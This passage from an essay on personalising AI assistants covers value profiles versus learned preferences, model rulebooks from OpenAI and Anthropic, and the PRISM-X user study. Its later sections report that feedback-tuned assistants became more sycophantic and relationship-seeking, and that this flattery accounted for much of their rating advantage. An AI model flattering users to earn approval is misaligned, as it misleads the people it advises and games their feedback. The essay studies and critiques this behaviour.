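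These rules fit some methods of personalisation better than others. The model has an explicit instruction if the parent writes "put my career first", but only a guess if a system infers that priority from forty ratings, and a user embedding doesn't record which parts are guesses. OpenAI also wants its models to answer fully and accurately when asked how they used context. A model could quote a written profile in its answer, but not an embedding. It is less clear how the rules apply to a values questionnaire, because the answers are the parent's own, but agreeing that achievement matters isn't quite the same as asking for advice that favours it.

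OpenAI also limits how far the model may go in the other direction. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage on users who might regret a choice, such as sending an angry email. The model can raise considerations the user has overlooked and help them reflect, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. So the assistant could ask whether the parent has thought about the school holidays, but it shouldn't quietly weaken the case for the promotion because it expects the parent to regret taking it.

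OpenAI had explained this restraint in March 2026, before the rewrite. It wrote in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that training models to obey only the instructions it considers good for society would leave it "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". OpenAI's approach differs from the balance that Gabriel and colleagues describe, because it accounts for society's claims mainly through fixed limits and usually lets the user's instructions prevail within them. The October version asks models to consider the circumstances of the people affected. But Mowshowitz reports that it also now lets users override the rule about controlling an action's side effects, and that the most basic prohibitions haven't changed.

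Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* presents the company's January 2026 rulebook for its Claude models as a description of the kind of entity it wants Claude to be, with the reasons behind it, and says that the text directly shapes Claude's behaviour through training. Mowshowitz contrasts this emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. The difference affects where a user meets a limit. A model that relies on judgement may be better at telling an ambitious parent from a manager who wants to frighten an employee, even if both have the same profile. But neither user can look up in advance exactly how far the model will go.

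Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as the documents describe. The documents are also least helpful in difficult cases. Mowshowitz complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers and so don't show what the model should do in those cases.

### Whose values are in the default?

An assistant with limited personalisation still gives advice shaped by the values of whoever trained it. Kirk and colleagues call ordinary training on feedback "implicit personalisation", because it fits the model to the people who supplied the ratings. They also speak of a "tyranny of the crowdworker". In one project from the early 2020s, five contractors supplied half the data, and in another about twenty workers supplied 80 per cent. Most such workers were in the United States.

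Those figures are old, and larger groups of raters would not make the result neutral. Zhang and colleagues, for example, found the same secular lean in the English replies of every model they tested. Written rulebooks express values too. In *Claude's constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith hope that developers can help powerful models "embody the best in humanity", but people disagree about what that is. If every resident of the town used the same assistant, they would have some common ground, but a company would have chosen much of it.

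This is a good reply to anyone who defends a single assistant as impartial, but it is weaker against limits in general. A rule against helping to deceive customers also reflects values, but people with very different profiles can accept it, since anyone can be a customer. The same isn't true of a default that favours evenings at home over a better job. If no rule is neutral, it matters more who makes the rules and whether others can challenge them. OpenAI has asked the public where they disagree with its new balance, but the company still decides what to do with the answers, so this falls well short of the fair deliberation that Gabriel and colleagues have in mind.

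### Career advice for someone who puts wealth and status first

Consider a person who ranks wealth and status above everything else. They are stuck in a dead-end job and have a better-paid offer to sell a product that they know has faults. They ask an assistant what to do. A simple way to model the advice is to score each option as follows:

score = (1 − w) × wealth and status + w × welfare of others

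Here w is the weight on other people's welfare, from 0 to 1. This person's own weight is 0.1. The ratings below, out of 10, are invented:

| Option | Wealth and status | Welfare of others | Score, w = 0.1 | Score, w = 0.4 | Score, w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the old job | 3 | 6 | 3.3 | 4.2 | 5.1 |
| Take the offer and sell honestly | 7 | 4 | 6.7 | 5.8 | 4.9 |
| Take the offer and hide the faults | 9 | 0 | 8.1 | 5.4 | 2.7 |

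With no limits, the assistant would help this person deceive customers. A *limit on conduct* removes the third option, hiding the faults, without changing the weight. The assistant then advises taking the job and selling honestly, which scores 6.7 against 3.3 for staying in the current job. A *limit on values* keeps all three options but raises the weight. Raising it to 0.4 leads to the same advice, but less securely. If hiding the faults paid slightly better, with a rating of 10 instead of 9, its score would rise to 6.0 and it would again be the top option. At a weight of 0.7, deception scores far below the best option, but the assistant also advises an ambitious person to stay in a dead-end job.

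The limit on conduct seems better here. A large enough reward can outweigh a concern for others, but it can't make the assistant consider an option it has ruled out. The limit also respects the person's right to want money. Under Kirk and colleagues' tiers, the law or the provider would prohibit the deception and the user would set the weight. OpenAI's rules support the same approach if the person has stated their priorities. The assistant could add that a scandal over the product would damage the person's income and reputation, which is useful to someone who cares about little else. It should describe the product's faults the same way whatever the user values.

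But a limit on conduct does not prevent every harm. Even if the user sells honestly, other people end up worse off than if the user had stayed in the old job, with a rating of 4 rather than 6. One careers adviser who overlooked this would make little difference, but an assistant that gave the same advice to millions of people could make it noticeably easier for such companies to recruit. Developers could have the assistant mention the effect on customers while still recommending what fits the user's priorities.

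Someone also has to decide which conduct to rule out. Hiding a dangerous fault is an easy case. Staying silent about a minor fault, or using a legal sales script that pressures elderly customers, is much harder, and people's values will affect how they judge it. Limits on conduct therefore also depend on values, but a provider can at least publish the limits and users can dispute them.

A limit on values is much easier to miss. If an assistant used a weight of 0.4 without saying so, this person would get sensible-looking advice and have no way of knowing that it was based on someone else's priorities. Something like this may already happen by accident, because models are a worse fit for people who prize power and achievement than for other people. A developer who wants a minimum weight on other people's welfare should tell users about it.

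## Whether preferences or values better represent what a person cares about

The scores in the wealth-and-status example represent what a person cares about as numbers. A system could estimate those numbers from the person's choices or from a questionnaire, and so far the difference between these methods has seemed mainly practical. Some philosophers and AI researchers think it is more than practical, because they doubt that a list of someone's choices, however long, records what that person cares about.

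### Six things an assistant could follow

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six targets that developers could set for an AI system. Here they are, applied to the parent:

| Target | What the assistant would do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Write the acceptance letter exactly as asked | The wording may not capture what the parent wants |
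| Expressed intentions | Work out what the parent meant by the request | The parent may be misinformed, or mean harm |
| Revealed preferences | Infer from past choices that career usually wins | Many motives fit the same choices, and people sometimes choose what harms them |
| Informed preferences | Advise what the parent would want with full information and sound reasoning | Someone has to work out what that is, and an informed person can still want something harmful |
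| Interests | Advise what is best for the parent's health, relationships and security | What benefits the parent may wrong somebody else |
| Values | Do what it morally ought to do, as the parent or society sees it | People disagree about morality and about who should decide |

Gabriel favours aligning assistants with values because moral principles can combine the other targets, such as preferences. One such principle, from John Stuart Mill, would let a user direct the assistant freely except where this harms other people. Developers don't have to settle whether moral truths exist, since in practice they can only align a system with beliefs about value.

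"Values" here means beliefs about what is good or right. Schwartz's questionnaire doesn't measure these beliefs, since someone can prize power over others without thinking it morally good. A value profile therefore fits better under informed preferences, as a way of guessing what the parent would choose if they had their general priorities clearly in mind. Ratings fall under revealed preferences, although they show only which reply the parent liked.

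One of Gabriel's objections to revealed preferences applies to both methods. People adapt to their circumstances, and those with few opportunities may come to want less. A parent whose employer has passed them over for promotion for ten years may have stopped hoping to advance. Their ratings would reflect those lowered hopes, and so might their answer to a survey item about success.

### Are preferences basic?

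The most detailed critique comes from Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They use the term *preferentism* for a cluster of four claims:

1. People behave roughly as if they were maximising a score that sums up their preferences.
2. A rational agent, human or artificial, maximises the expected value of such a score.
3. An assistant that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible.
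4. An assistant that serves many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

Most preference learning assumes that people are more likely to choose options with higher expected utility. In a standard version, the probability of a choice is proportional to e^(βU), where U is the choice's expected utility and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. With two options and a β of 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula.

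Suppose that half the time, the parent picks the reply that favours the children. The formula implies that the two replies have equal scores. But family and career may be good in such different ways that neither option is better and they aren't equal either, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call a *preferential gap*. Adding £500 to the salary on offer can help distinguish the two cases. If the options had been equal, the extra money should make the parent favour the career option, at least slightly. If the parent is as torn as before, no pair of scores can describe their attitude. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people did have incomplete preferences of this kind.

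A defender of the claim about rationality could reply that the parent ought to settle on a ranking, because people with gaps in their preferences can be exploited. Suppose the parent is offered the promotion with a £500 bonus. They don't prefer it to their current job, so they agree to turn it down. They don't prefer their current job to the promotion without the bonus either, so they then agree to accept that promotion. Each choice seemed acceptable, but together they cost the parent £500. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, drawing on work by Thornley and by Petersen, answer that the parent can avoid the loss by never accepting an option worse than one they have already turned down. That rule would stop the parent from accepting the promotion without the bonus, but wouldn't require them to rank the promotion against their current job.

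Being torn does not seem to be a mistake, and if it isn't, an assistant giving advice has no error to correct. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn about systems that steer people into particular careers before they have formed a preference, because designers programmed the systems to treat those careers as best.

Saying that an assistant should satisfy a person's preferences leaves open which ones. The parent may lean towards the promotion at the office on Monday and against it at bath time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences like these from reasons and values. "Preference" is a *thin* concept because it ranks one option above another without giving a reason. Concepts such as honesty or health are *thick*, because they both describe something and evaluate it.

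They suggest modelling a decision in three steps. The parent first judges each option by several thick concepts, such as being a dependable parent and doing worthwhile work, then weighs these judgements against one another as far as possible, and finally chooses. A system that learns from choices has data on only the last step. If the parent took the promotion to pay school fees, a scholarship could reverse the decision, but the record of choices would not predict that.

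Choices are therefore an incomplete guide, but they may still be good evidence. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves describe the preferences that developers collect as information about what people care about. They also point out that many ratings aren't personal preferences, because raters often judge whether a reply is helpful or truthful. The parent could give a high rating to a well-argued case for the promotion and still turn the promotion down.

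The usual mathematical argument about combining many people's preferences assumes that everyone's preferences fit on a numerical scale, so it doesn't cover a parent who can't rank the options.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers should instead aim for the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant admits what it doesn't know about the user, recognises that some choices are hard, and helps the user make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. By that standard, Poole and Jahanbakhsh's system gives the wrong kind of help with the hardest dilemmas, because it must recommend one side in every reply.

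However, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues limit their critique, accepting numerical rewards for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, planning a trip or solving homework problems, where people readily trade off one consideration against another. Few people start a conversation with a chatbot by asking about a conflict between values, so treating preferences as basic probably does little harm in most conversations.

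### Preferences, text and thick models

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, extend this critique to values that developers or users write down as text. They compare three ways of representing what people care about. (Gabriel is also one of the paper's many authors, so its agreement with the two earlier papers isn't independent support.) This is roughly what each might record about the parent:

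| Representation | Example | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences | Chose the promotion over staying | Whether the reason was ambition, impulse, habit or pressure from relatives |
| Values as text | "Family comes first" | Whether this means being at home or earning more |
| Thick model | Considers whether the children can rely on them at bedtime, because trust matters in a family | Whether a working system could build and use such records |

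Like other critics, Edelman and colleagues object that choices don't reveal the motives behind them. Asking more questions doesn't entirely solve the problem, because the number of possible comparisons is infinite and anyone choosing among them already needs some idea of what people value. Shenfeld and colleagues' system had a version of this problem, since its questions could cover only qualities that its base rewards already distinguished.

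People can give reasons in text, but a model still has to interpret them. Edelman and colleagues imagine a student asking for the answers to a take-home exam. An assistant instructed to "be helpful" could supply the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the concepts. People also write slogans such as "Family Values", which may express loyalty to a political side more than anything about the writer's own family.

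The wording of Sorensen and colleagues' written profiles affected predictions much as a reader would expect, at least where the predictions differed sharply. Edelman and colleagues' conclusion that unstructured text gives no reliable basis for reasoning about values is therefore too strong for these profiles. Their criticism is stronger when a parent's profile contains both "family comes first" and "ambitious", with nothing to indicate how the two fit together.

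A *thick model of value* restricts what can count as a value and records how values support one another, but leaves people to decide which values they hold. Edelman and colleagues compare this to a grammar, which constrains sentences without dictating what anyone says. Their main example is moral graph elicitation, a method by Klingefjord and colleagues. A language model interviews people about what they would pay attention to when choosing a reply in a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some participants who at first wanted the reply to cite the Bible against abortion came to focus on whether the girl could talk to trusted mentors. Participants then judge whether someone who moves from one value to another in that situation becomes wiser, and their answers form a graph of which values people consider wiser.

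In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win, which is impressive for such a divisive subject. But the method was designed to find values for a whole group, and a fair process may not accurately show what one parent cares about. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations.

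The restriction on what counts as a value is also less neutral than a rule of grammar. Klingefjord and colleagues exclude criteria that are only a means to something else, and Edelman and colleagues give "acquiring wealth" as an example. Schwartz's list, by contrast, includes power over resources. A Schwartz profile would therefore include the top priority of someone who puts wealth first, but an interviewer using the thick model might keep asking what they wanted the money for.

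### Does a questionnaire score escape the critique?

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) report that most research on aligning AI with values has relied on preferences. Of the 94 papers they read, 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in for values, 79 per cent neither defined nor described values, and 90 per cent treated values as measurable. Only 3 per cent described values in a thick way.

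The sample partly explains these results. Smart and colleagues started from four influential papers, at least three of them about training models on human preferences, and drew the rest from papers published between 2016 and 2024 that cite them. The sample was therefore bound to contain a lot of preference learning, and it misses the recent work on value profiles. Some of the categories were also hard to apply. Two readers of the same paper agreed 89 per cent of the time on whether it treated values as measurable, but only 53 per cent of the time on whether its account was thick or thin. The 3 per cent figure is therefore very rough.

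Smart and colleagues don't regard Schwartz's theory as a solution, because they consider it individualistic and, in the end, *monistic*, meaning that it reduces all values to one by resolving conflicts through a hierarchy of importance. The criticism of monism seems wrong for the theory itself, since Schwartz's nineteen values remain distinct, and putting caring above achievement doesn't turn achievement into a kind of caring. The criticism does fit the way Poole and Jahanbakhsh use the scores. Their formula ranks every value on one scale, which assumes that the values are comparable in the way Zhi-Xuan and colleagues dispute.

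Part of the critique does not apply to a questionnaire, because it asks about aims rather than options. A high score for caring suggests a possible reason for turning down the promotion, which a record of the refusal alone does not provide. The questionnaire's fixed list of values also meets Edelman and colleagues' requirement that good questions be based on a theory of value.

The parent may rate caring highly because relatives expect it, so a survey answer can reflect social pressure as well as values, just as a choice can. A score of 0.9 for caring also doesn't distinguish a parent who wants to be home at bedtime from one who wants to pay for a better school. But crude scores may do no harm if an assistant uses them to notice that the promotion puts two of the parent's important values in conflict, and to ask what each would mean in this case, rather than to recommend a choice.

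### Why defend preferences?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces economists' thin concept of preference to Vilfredo Pareto, who argued that since nobody could accurately measure pleasure, social scientists should work only with the order in which people rank things. John Harsanyi later gave preferences a moral role, writing that in deciding what is good for someone, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". De Vita, who quotes this principle in *Individual preferences and social justice*, finds it disturbing. Its appeal for the parent is that neither the assistant nor its developer gets to decide that the parent's reasons aren't good enough.

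One can defer to people without believing that they are always right. Thoma (2020), in *Wellbeing and human development*, notes that deference can rest on respect for autonomy, or on humility about how well anyone can know what is good for another person. Humility seems especially fitting for an assistant that knows the parent only through forty ratings or a six-minute survey.

The hardest cases are preferences with no settled reason behind them. Sugden (2005), in *Taking unconsidered preferences seriously*, reports that people who face the same choice twice within a few minutes choose differently about a quarter of the time. In one experiment, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec mentioned to each person a sum based on their social security number, then asked what payment they would accept for listening to an unpleasant noise. People with high numbers asked for 60 per cent more than those with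 low ones.

Sugden defends unstable preferences. He imagines going into a shop for a newspaper on a hot day and seeing chilled sweet drinks. He normally dislikes sweetness, but he is thirsty and buys one. He wouldn't have bought it if the cans had been on a lower shelf. His preference is unstable, but he values being able to act on it, and that judgement is stable when he reflects on it. He adds that someone can hold this view and still accept certain restrictions on their own choices.

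In a later paper, *Why incoherent preferences do not justify paternalism*, Sugden (2008) disputes the claim that inconsistency makes some paternalism inevitable because somebody has to decide which preference counts. He points to markets as a system that runs on a non-paternalistic principle. An assistant can't follow that example completely, because it has to mention either the salary or the children first, and the order may influence the parent much as the shelf influenced Sugden.

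Sugden's argument also gives preference learning less support than it may seem to. He values the opportunity to choose for himself. A system that predicts the parent's choice and acts on the prediction takes that opportunity away, even if the prediction is correct. The argument supports an assistant that sets out the options and does what the parent decides, whichever method it uses to learn about the parent.

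Other defenders correct preferences before relying on them. In *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Fumagalli (2025) distinguishes between the preferences people actually have, the ones they form with accurate information and careful thought, and the ideal ones they would have with complete information and unlimited mental powers. Fumagalli defends the second kind, which allows for some ignorance and inconsistency.

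One method he discusses, by Bernheim and Rangel, counts an option as better for someone only if they never choose the alternative when both are available. If the parent favours the promotion in a long reply but favours staying in their current job in a short one, the method does not rank either option above the other. It can discount a choice only if the parent demonstrably misunderstood the options, for example by thinking the new job pays £10,000 more when the figure in the letter is £4,000. An assistant could apply this cautious correction by checking the letter.

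People also have preferences about their preferences. *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences* argues that these second-order preferences add information about what people value and who they wish to become. A parent may keep choosing advice about status while wishing that status mattered less to them. Such a wish looks very much like a value, so here the case for preferences comes close to the case for values.

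Edelman and colleagues object that all such corrections bring in outside judgements, because a list of choices doesn't determine how much information is enough or which circumstances distort a choice. Fumagalli largely agrees that reconstructing informed preferences takes assumptions about what makes a life go well, but doesn't count this against the method, because any account of welfare needs such assumptions. So they disagree less about the facts than about whether to correct preferences or start from something else.

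### What evidence could decide

Several parts of the dispute can be tested. Sugden treats it as an empirical question whether people have stable, coherent preferences beneath their changing choices, and describes the evidence as mixed. Researchers could give the same people dilemmas like the promotion several weeks apart, and improve one option slightly to see how many remain torn. They could also test whether reasons carry over to new situations better than choices do, by asking people questions about one subject and using the answers to predict their decisions on another. A thick model would have to predict those decisions better than a plain paragraph does to justify the extra work.

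Predicting what a person will do can't settle whether an assistant should serve their stated values or the preferences shown by their choices. Suppose a parent ranks caring first in every survey but puts work first in every real decision. Researchers could establish this mismatch and would probably predict that the parent will take a promotion. One person could still interpret the results as weakness of will, while another could conclude that the survey answers were never quite sincere. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes preferences as layered in this way and finds it unclear which layer should have authority.

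Asking the parent a year later wouldn't resolve it either. A parent who took the job may have come to care more about work, and one who stayed may have come to care more about home, so either could approve of their choice. The assistant's advice may also have contributed to that approval. *Constructive Alignment* points out that a standard based only on satisfying expressed preferences can't distinguish a system that respects people from one that meets the standard by shaping what they want.

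*Positive Alignment* (2026) asks when an AI system may resist someone's stated preferences for the sake of their long-term flourishing, and who has the standing to define flourishing. It concludes that these questions have no purely technical answers. An assistant could avoid answering them by showing the parent the mismatch and asking about it. But it would still have to decide whether to raise the subject, and a parent who only wanted help with an acceptance letter might reasonably find the question intrusive.

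## Which method people preferred when both were tested

In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues had people talk to several assistants side by side without knowing which was which. One had a description of the user in its prompt, and another had been trained on that user's ratings. This kind of comparison can show which assistant people would rather use, though researchers may not be able to settle which layer of a person's preferences should have authority.

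### The four assistants

The ratings came from PRISM, a dataset that Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues collected in November and December 2023 and described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). Participants rated up to four models in each conversation, then continued with the one they had rated highest. The researchers asked each participant to have two conversations about anything, two about something important to them, such as work or family, and two about something controversial.

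PRISM also asked people what they wanted from an assistant in general. Nearly everyone wanted replies to be factual, fluent and helpful, with average scores between 86 and 89 out of 100. People disagreed much more about whether an assistant should reflect their own values, with an average score of 54 and answers across the whole scale. These general preferences correlated only weakly with the reasons people later gave for picking a reply. A description based on what people say they want may therefore be a poor guide to which reply they will like.

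In September 2025, 530 of the participants, from 52 countries, came back to compare four versions of Llama 3.1:

| Assistant | Model | Extra training | Information about the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 8 billion parameters | None | None |
| Pooled tuning | 8 billion | DPO on everyone's PRISM ratings | None |
| Individual tuning | 8 billion | Personalised DPO on the same ratings | An embedding learned from the user's ratings |
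| Prompting | 8 or 70 billion | None | Demographics, either alone or with the user's written instructions and a summary by GPT-4o |

Each participant wrote an opening message, saw a reply from each of the four assistants and picked a favourite. They then talked to all four for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated them from 0 to 100, and said how much they would pay for a weekly subscription. They did this four times, once for each of PRISM's three kinds of conversation and once for a new kind, about their emotional wellbeing.

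### Tuning won, but mostly without the individual

| Measure | Generic | Pooled tuning | Individual tuning | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of first-reply choices | 22.0% | 28.5% | 31.8% | 17.7% |
| Odds of ranking first after the conversation, relative to generic | 1 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Rating, relative to generic | 0 | +4.33 | +5.78 | −3.61 |
| Weekly price, relative to generic | 0 | +$0.33 | +$0.43 | −$0.22 |

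If the assistants had been equally good, each would have received about 25 per cent of the first choices. Both tuned assistants beat the generic one on every measure, and prompting came last every time. The advantage of tuning was about the same on all four subjects, including emotional wellbeing. (The prices were hypothetical, since nobody could actually buy a subscription.)

Individual tuning did only slightly better than pooled tuning. Its ratings were 1.46 points higher out of 100, which is unlikely to be chance, but the differences in first choices and rankings were too small to rule out chance. Kirk and colleagues estimate that a participant would rank individual tuning above pooled tuning 51 per cent of the time, and above the generic assistant 59 per cent of the time. Three-quarters of the improvement in ratings came from training on everybody's feedback, with no information about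 who was asking.

The result fits the small gains that user-specific reward models have made on PRISM. *Training-Free Personalisation of LLMs*, which used activation steering on the same dataset, also found that the extra benefit of steering for each user was within sampling error. The earlier explanations apply here too, since each person gave few ratings and the replies they rated were often alike. The ratings were also nearly two years old by the time of the test. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people's preferences overlap more than one might expect, because training one model on feedback from people who disagree didn't seem to make it worse for any of them.

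Even the 1.46 points may not all come from knowing the individual, because nobody tried an assistant fitted to somebody else. Shenfeld and colleagues' test with volunteers also lacked this comparison.

### How much was length?

First replies averaged 306 characters from the generic assistant, 355 from the tuned assistants and 262 from the prompted one. Each additional 100 characters multiplied a reply's odds of being the favourite by about 1.57. Being 44 characters shorter would therefore give the prompted assistant's reply 1.57^(−0.44), or about 0.82, times the odds of the generic one. The actual figure was 0.80, so length alone predicts nearly all of the prompted assistant's disadvantage.

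The researchers repeated their analysis with length held constant. These are the results relative to the generic assistant, before and after the correction:

| Measure | Pooled tuning | Individual tuning | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice (odds) | 1.31 → 1.02 | 1.46 → 1.14 | 0.80 → 0.98 |
| Ranked first (odds) | 1.60 → 1.19 | 1.70 → 1.19 | 0.80 → 1.00 |
| Rating (points) | +4.33 → +2.54 | +5.78 → +3.26 | −3.61 → −1.96 |

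Individual tuning still has a small advantage over the generic assistant on all three measures, but the disadvantage of prompting remains only in the ratings. The gap between individual and pooled tuning disappears in the rankings and halves to about 0.7 points in the ratings.

The correction for length is most reliable for first choices. After that, people may have had longer conversations with an assistant because they liked it. If so, holding length constant removes some of the preference the researchers wanted to measure. A longer reply may also add something useful. All four assistants had instructions to write about 50 words, and at that length one more sentence could be the only one that mentions the parent's children.

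### Why the descriptions didn't help

Length explains why participants liked prompting less than the generic assistant, but not why information about the user did not improve the replies. Out-of-date information is probably not the reason. Kirk and colleagues showed participants the instructions they had written in 2023, and 92 per cent agreed that these still represented their preferences. People may find it easy to agree with their own words, and 47 per cent edited the text when invited to, though most of the edits were small. The only theme that became clearly more common was a wish for personalised guidance, which rose from 42.2 to 49.8 per cent of participants. These results cover preferences about how an assistant should behave, not the broader values that Schwartz's questionnaire measures.

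The amount of information made little difference either. Assistants given the full summary scored less than one point above those given only demographics, well within the margin of error. Model size mattered more. Surprisingly, participants rated the prompted 70-billion-parameter model 6 points below the prompted 8-billion-parameter one, perhaps because the larger model kept more strictly to the 50-word limit. The smaller prompted model scored about the same as the generic assistant built on it, so the descriptions seem to have neither helped nor harmed in this test.

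One possible explanation is that the summaries were too general. The example in the paper describes a retired man who values "collaborative principles" and likes answers that are factual, neutral and well structured. Many people would like such answers, and the description would hardly help an assistant advise him on a hard decision. GPT-4o's instructions also included a sample summary very similar to this one, which may have led it to use the same bland wording in other people's summaries.

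Prompting also failed to make the replies feel personal. Participants picked the reply they liked best and also the one that seemed most personalised, and the four assistants ranked in the same order on both. The two picks matched 79 per cent of the time, so people may call a reply personalised partly because they like it. The prompts that contained summaries also told the model not to mention the description, which would have hidden the most obvious sign of personalisation.

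### What the tuned assistants did differently

GPT-5.4 graded the conversations from 1 to 10 on four traits. *Sycophancy* covered excessive agreement and flattery. *Relationship-seeking* meant behaving like a friend rather than a tool, for example by claiming to share the user's experiences. The researchers then estimated how much each trait raised the ratings, with length and the other traits held constant:

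| Trait | Change with tuning | Rating points for each extra point of the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | +0.46 | 4.88 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | 2.25 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | 1.11 |
| Opinionatedness | −0.11 | About 0 |

Multiplying the two columns gives a rough idea of what people were rewarding. The tuned assistants would gain about 2.2 points from being more specific, 1.1 from being more sycophantic and 0.7 from being more relationship-seeking. These are correlations, so the true effects could differ. They suggest that people mainly liked concrete replies, which is reassuring, but that nearly half of the combined gain came from sycophancy and relationship-seeking. A parent might rate a reply higher because it starts by calling them devoted, even if its advice about the promotion is no better.

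Learning from one person's feedback didn't prevent sycophancy. The individually tuned assistant had the highest average sycophancy score of the four, at 3.1 out of 10, and also scored highest for relationship-seeking and specificity. That sycophancy score is still fairly low, and participants had only short conversations. The study didn't test whether the flattery led anyone to a worse decision.

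### What people were willing to share

At the end, participants rated six sources of information that an assistant could use to personalise its replies. For each source, they said how useful it would be, how comfortable they would feel, and whether they would still be in control. These are the averages of the three answers:

| Source | Acceptability (0–100) |
|---|---|
| Written instructions | 76 |
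| Ratings of replies | 73 |
| Full chat history | 64 |
| Demographics | 61 |
| Psychological characteristics | 50 |
| Facial expressions and eye movements, through a camera | 36 |

Kirk and colleagues call the first two sources active because users supply the information on purpose. They call the other four passive. Active sources averaged 74.2, and passive ones averaged 52.5. Chat history scored 71 for usefulness but 58 for control.

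People's attitudes in the survey only partly matched their choices. Ratings did well in both, but written instructions, the source people found most acceptable, were part of the least successful method. A developer who relied only on the survey might build an assistant that users approve of in principle but don't much like talking to.

A values questionnaire is hard to place on this list. It is active, because the user fills it in deliberately. But the result describes the user's character, which brings it close to the survey's category of psychological characteristics, whose examples were mood, personality traits and mental health. The parent might gladly answer 57 questions about their values and still dislike an assistant storing a score for how much they value power. The participants may also have been unusually favourable towards ratings, since all of them had twice volunteered for a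 study that consisted largely of rating replies.

An assistant could also learn without asking for ratings, from behaviour such as which reply a user responds to first or how much they write. In PRISM-X, these signals indicated the same favourite as people's rankings, ratings and prices in about 30 to 39 per cent of cases, not far above the 25 per cent expected by chance. Ratings and prices agreed with each other 72 per cent of the time.

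### Simulated users

Many of the methods in this field have never been tested with real users. Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, examined 31 papers on personalisation from ACL 2025, a leading conference on language technology. Only two included studies with the system's intended users.

To see how much this matters, Kirk and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. It received the person's demographics, written instructions and statement of values. In one version, it ranked the assistants after reading the real person's four conversations, and in the other, it ranked them after holding its own conversations.

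| | Picked the person's favourite assistant |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 25% |
| Simulated user with its own conversations | 32.3% |
| Simulated user with the real conversations | 40.1% |
| The person's own ratings, compared with their ranking | 68.8% |

The last row is a realistic upper limit, because people who rank four conversations and then rate them don't always agree with themselves. Even when it could read the real conversations, the simulated user got only about a third of the way from guessing to that limit.

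The simulated users matched real people much better on overall results, with average preferences that correlated at 0.98 or higher. But in the version with real conversations, the simulated users ranked pooled tuning above individual tuning. A developer could therefore use simulation to find out that tuning beats a poor prompt, but it was unreliable on whether adapting to the individual adds anything, the question that matters most for personalisation.

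The simulated users also behaved differently from real people. When they held their own conversations, they ranked the first assistant in the list best 44.9 per cent of the time and the last one 7.2 per cent, whereas real people showed only a slight bias towards the last. The simulated users favoured stock subjects such as remote work and work–life balance. They also flattered the assistants much more, scoring 3.4 out of 10 for sycophancy compared with 1.2 for real users. In conversations with real users, flattery from either side tended to produce more from the other, but when a simulated user became more flattering, the assistant became less so. A test with simulated users could therefore miss flattery that would escalate between real users and assistants.

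This weakens several of the more impressive results for learning from feedback. For example, the high win rates that Shenfeld and colleagues and Nam and colleagues reported on PRISM came from automated judges. PRISM-X tested neither method, and its own summaries came from a model not trained for the task, so it doesn't refute either result. But its real participants gave personalisation a far smaller advantage, so claims based only on simulated users need testing with real people before anyone relies on them.

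GPT-4o was already an old model, and Kirk and colleagues expect better simulators to do better. But Balepur and colleagues found a similar problem with a different task. They built a research assistant that infers a scholar's interests from papers, and it did well when language models judged it on synthetic users. Interviews with 21 real users revealed nine kinds of error that the language models had missed, such as profiles that overstated a person's expertise. When the researchers asked language models to predict whether users would be satisfied, the predictions were never better than guessing the most common answer every time.

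### A longer test with questionnaires

PRISM-X tested profiles made from demographics and summaries. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing a questionnaire. In this Google DeepMind study, 992 people talked to an assistant about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's assistant had a profile based on a long survey of personality, life events and hobbies. A second group's had summaries of the earlier conversations, and a third group's had no personal information.

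Participants rated both personalised assistants as much more personal than the ordinary one, but not as more useful, competent or appropriate. All three groups found their assistant increasingly useful over the week, at about the same rate. After the first session, people with personalised assistants were roughly 0.4 standard deviations less willing to take the advice than people with the ordinary one. By the fifth day, this gap had about halved for the group with survey profiles.

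The instructions to personalise may have put people off. On the first day, the second group's assistant had the same instructions but no earlier conversations to draw on, and its advice suffered almost as much as the first group's. Akbulut and colleagues suggest another explanation, that people may resent an assistant that seems to know them too soon.

Each participant used only one assistant, so nobody could compare personalised advice with ordinary advice. The profiles also weren't value profiles, and unlike Poole and Jahanbakhsh's system, neither study had a step for picking out the values that mattered for a particular question. So neither study shows whether people would prefer advice based on a measured and well-chosen set of values.

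### A fair comparison

Kirk and colleagues warn that their result applies to small models with simple prompts, and that prompting probably works better on leading models. A fairer experiment would begin with a stronger model and tune it on pooled feedback. PRISM-X gave only the feedback methods that advantage, and it was worth more than anything specific to the individual. Every participant would complete the Portrait Values Questionnaire and compare pairs of replies, and would then judge six versions of the assistant:

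| Version | Value profile | Embedding from feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | – | – |
| Values only | Own | – |
| Feedback only | – | Own |
| Both | Own | Own |
| Stranger's values | Another participant's | – |
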